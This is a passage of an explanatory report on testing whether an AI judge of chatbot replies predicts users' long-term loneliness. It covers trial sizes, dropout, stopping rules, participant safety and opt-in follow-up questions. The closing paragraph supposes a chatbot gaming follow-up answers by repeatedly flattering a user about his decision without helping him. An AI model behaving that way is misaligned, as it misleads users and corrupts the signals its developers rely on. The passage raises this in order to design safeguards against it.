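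Dropout depends partly on pay and effort. Kirk and colleagues paid a fixed wage with bonuses for each completed week, and 91% of the people who started the conversations finished the four weeks. Zhao and colleagues had lost 20% of their participants by the end of the experiment and about 30% two weeks later. A trial might lose half its participants by week 26, and would then need to have recruited 1,130 people per group to have 565 left. Uneven dropout between groups would be worse, since it can undo the randomisation.

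A company with groups of 10,000 users, as on Chai, could detect a difference of 0.04 SD without a starting survey if everyone answered the final one. If one in ten answered, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.13 SD, so even a large company has to persuade people to answer.

### Rivals to the judge

A judge is worth using only if it predicts outcomes better than cheaper or more established measures. A re-scoring study can include each of these measures in the same equation as the judge's score. A new trial could use each measure to choose among the eight candidates for a separate group, which would add about 810 people per measure.

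Minutes of use are free to collect and users' ratings nearly free, but the timing of the ratings matters. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of their warm chatbots faded, and they conclude that short-term preferences systematically overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour later. A fair comparison would therefore test ratings from the first week and the last week separately. The last week's ratings may predict loneliness better, but a developer has to wait a month for them.

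Expert raters can read only a sample. If two clinicians both read three conversations from each of 400 people, at ten minutes a conversation, the work takes 400 hours. The judge should score the same 1,200 conversations, so that it doesn't gain an advantage by seeing more of each person's replies. If the judge predicts loneliness about as well as the clinicians do, it could replace them for this purpose.

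The most interesting comparison is between the judge's welfare verdicts and a forecast from the same model. The researchers give the model a person's conversations and starting loneliness score and ask it to predict the score at week 12, rather than asking whether a reply serves the user's long-term interests. The forecast is easier to check than a verdict. If the model predicts that Leila's loneliness will fall by 0.3 points and it falls by 0.1, the error is 0.2 points, whereas a verdict of 4 out of 5 doesn't imply any particular change in loneliness.

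If the direct forecast does better than the welfare verdict, the model can use information in the conversation that the rubric leaves out. But it may forecast well only because it can tell who is depressed, which doesn't help in choosing a reply. The new trial would test this by having the model forecast the person's loneliness after each of the eight candidate replies. It may well make the same forecast for all eight, since a single reply rarely changes how someone feels three months later. The researchers would then have to ask the model to forecast the effect of many replies in the same style.

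### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before the study, researchers should write down what result would make them stop using the judge. Otherwise, a developer that has spent a year on a judge may find reasons to keep it even if it does badly. For the re-scoring study, researchers could require the judge to add at least 0.5 percentage points to a forecast based on starting loneliness, minutes and ratings. The judge in the invented example added only 0.2, so it would fail.

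The rule for the new trial must specify the smallest benefit worth having. One candidate is 0.10 SD, the effect that two weeks without AI had on loneliness. In the MIT trial, where the SD was 0.77, this would be about 0.08 points on the four-point scale, or roughly six users in ten changing one of their eight answers by one step. The table applies this kind of rule to four invented results, each with 565 people finishing in each group and a correlation of 0.8 between starting and final loneliness.

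| Fall in loneliness due to the top-scored replies (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.12 SD (0.05 to 0.19) | The judge passes |
| 0.05 SD (−0.02 to 0.12) | Inconclusive |
| 0.01 SD (−0.06 to 0.08) | The judge fails, because a benefit of 0.10 SD is unlikely |
| −0.10 SD (−0.17 to −0.03) | The judge fails, and its preferred replies made people lonelier |

The rule should also cover dependence. A developer could require that dependence rise by no more than 0.10 SD in the top-score group. Otherwise, a judge could pass even if people in that group became less lonely but more dependent on the chatbot.

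If the judge's choices did not reduce loneliness, its scores might still be meaningful. The eight candidates may have been too alike, or no reply may make much difference to loneliness. A group whose replies were chosen by the clinicians would help to separate these explanations. If the clinicians' choices reduced loneliness and the judge's did not, the problem would be the judge's scoring.

Researchers also need to name the subgroups they will test and define them by facts from before the trial, such as prior use of chatbots for company or emotional support. Heavy use during the trial is unsuitable because the chatbot's replies may affect it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so every day. In a trial with 810 people per group, 4% is about 32 people per group, far too few to detect a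 plausible effect. A developer most worried about daily users would have to recruit them specially.

Comparing subgroups takes even more people. Detecting an overall effect of 0.10 SD requires about 2,260 people finishing in each group, and detecting that the effect is 0.10 SD larger in one half of the participants than in the other requires four times as many. A trial of this size can therefore justify at most one or two planned subgroup tests.

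Researchers can still change a plan after registering it publicly, but readers can see what changed. Zhao and colleagues registered one statistical method and used another for their main results. They disclosed this and reported that the registered type of analysis gave similar estimates. Kirk and colleagues listed where they had departed from their plan and separated their primary tests from the descriptive ones.

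### Protecting the participants

Before participants consent, the researchers should tell them that a computer program will choose among possible replies, that different groups will get different replies, and that the researchers will analyse what participants write. Participants needn't know which group they are in. After the trial, the researchers should tell them what it tested and which replies they got.

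Kirk and colleagues gave every conversation a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. The researchers also gave participants educational material every week, and at the end they explained the study's aims and offered resources on relationships with AI. In a 12-week trial, some people may become attached to the chatbot, so ending access abruptly could harm them. Letting everyone keep the ordinary chatbot afterwards would reduce that risk.

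An independent committee should be able to see results during the trial and stop it. If the committee checked for harm five times at the usual 5% level, it would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm even if the groups did not differ. A stricter rule would stop the trial if the top-score group were lonelier by 2.5 standard errors, which is about 0.13 SD with 280 people per group measured at the time of the check. The stopping rule would not cover individual emergencies, such as a participant writing about suicide. Trained staff would have to respond to these at once, even if contacting the person affected the data.

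The safety filter protects both groups, but it also removes the replies on which a judge's mistakes would be most serious. Researchers can recover some of the lost evidence by having the judge score the deleted replies too. If the judge ranked a deleted reply first for one message in a thousand, the developer would learn of a serious weakness without anyone having read those replies.

Some researchers would exclude people who are severely depressed or in crisis. This makes the trial safer, but its results don't apply to the users for whom a bad judge may matter most. A compromise is to include those of them who have a clinician and tell the clinician about the trial.

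### From one trial to many

A single trial shows whether one judge's choices helped users of one chatbot. A developer who wants to use the judge for release decisions needs to know whether chatbot versions that score higher generally leave people better off. This is called trial-level surrogacy, and testing it takes many comparisons.

One way to run a validation study is a trial with many groups. Suppose a company compares 20 new versions of its chatbot with the current one and recruits 810 people per group. If all 20 versions share one comparison group, the trial needs about 17,000 people, compared with 32,400 if each version has its own. The company then has two numbers for each version, its average score from the judge and its users' average loneliness. The judge should score the versions' replies to a fixed set of questions instead of the participants' own conversations, because chance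 differences between the groups could otherwise affect both numbers.

Even 20 versions would give a rough answer. If the effects on the score accounted for 60% of the variation in the effects on loneliness (R² = 0.6), the 95% interval for R² would run from about 0.26 to 0.82. With 50 versions, it would run from 0.40 to 0.75. These intervals assume that the company measures each effect without error, so the real ones would be wider.

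A company that already runs experiments on its product could collect the data more gradually by adding the eight loneliness questions to each experiment, for a random sample of users, and keeping the results in one place. After two years it might have 50 comparisons without running a special trial. It would need to include changes it decided not to release, since including only successful changes would make the judge look better than it is. It should also analyse small edits separately from new models.

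### Keeping the test useful when models change

A developer that replaces its judge can use the new one to rescore the conversations from a finished trial. It can do the same with a collection of 50 experiments, because the 50 effects on loneliness are already known and it only has to recalculate the judge's scores.

The archive would lose its usefulness if developers tested judges on it too freely. Each time a developer adjusts a judge's prompt after seeing a result, the next result becomes a little less trustworthy, because a prompt can look promising by chance, as the best of 20 useless wordings does. An outside body could hold the outcomes, accept scores from developers and return only a pass or a fail. It could also divide the participants' data into five sealed parts and open a new one each year.

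Re-scoring a trial's transcripts with a new judge doesn't repeat the trial, because the old judge chose the replies that participants got. A company could partly solve this by adding a group who get one of the eight candidate replies at random, and storing all eight. Some people in that group will happen to get more of the replies that a future judge would have scored highly. Because this is random, differences in how much help people needed can't confound the comparison.

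The drawback is that chance differences in scores average out. Over 100 messages, people's average scores would differ from their expected values by only about a tenth of the SD among candidates, compared with the 1.42 SD gap between the groups in the main trial. If the 1.42 SD gap lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD, a company would need about 57,000 people in the random group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Only the largest companies could do this, but they could then test any number of future judges on the same data.

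Anderson and colleagues recommend that providers repeat the same well-being evaluations after every major model update, to see whether the model has become more inclined to agree with people or to push back. Chehbouni and colleagues ask those who run a judge that changes over time to state how they will maintain or retire it. For a welfare judge, the plan could include running a new follow-up study each year and retiring the judge if it no longer predicts that year's outcomes.

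### Follow-up questions for ordinary users

Anderson and colleagues propose sending follow-up questions to users who opt in, days or weeks after a conversation, which would provide outcome data without recruiting people for trials. Providers would use the answers first to evaluate their models and later, "where validated", as training signals.

Suppose Marek asks a chatbot whether to lend his cousin money for a van, and agrees to a follow-up. Three weeks later he is asked whether he is glad of his decision and whether he and his cousin are still on good terms. The provider can link his answers to the judge's score for the reply. A single reply is more likely to affect these outcomes than general loneliness, because they are more closely related to the conversation.

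Anderson and colleagues discuss the objection that such answers can be biased and sparse. Marek may not reply if the loan went badly, and people with good results may answer more often. Randomising would help. If a random half of the users who opt in get the top-scored reply and the rest get a middle-scored one, the provider can compare both the answers and the response rates. A difference in response rates would suggest that the groups had fared differently.

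The proposal doesn't specify what would count as validation. A reasonable test would be whether the short answers predict the fuller questionnaires at 12 and 26 weeks, and whether chatbot versions that improve the short answers also improve the questionnaire results. A user can be glad of a decision after three weeks and regret it after six months, especially if the chatbot praised it at the time.

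Anderson and colleagues also describe three kinds of training signal that require different amounts of resources. The least demanding would score single replies on behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's perspective, or comforting them without endorsing their view. These scores are effectively welfare verdicts, and Anderson and colleagues accept that they would need validating against outcomes that matter. The second signal, from the model mentioned earlier that predicts how a conversation will turn out, would require more resources. The third would require the most. It would compare whole conversations by their results, for example by preferring those that ended in less regret, and would need outcome data collected over time.

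Follow-up answers could become less reliable once a company trained a chatbot on them. The chatbot could raise Marek's answer by repeatedly assuring him that he had made the right choice, without improving the choice. A provider would therefore need to keep at least one outcome out of training, such as the loneliness questionnaire at 26 weeks, and check occasionally that follow-up answers still correlate with it.
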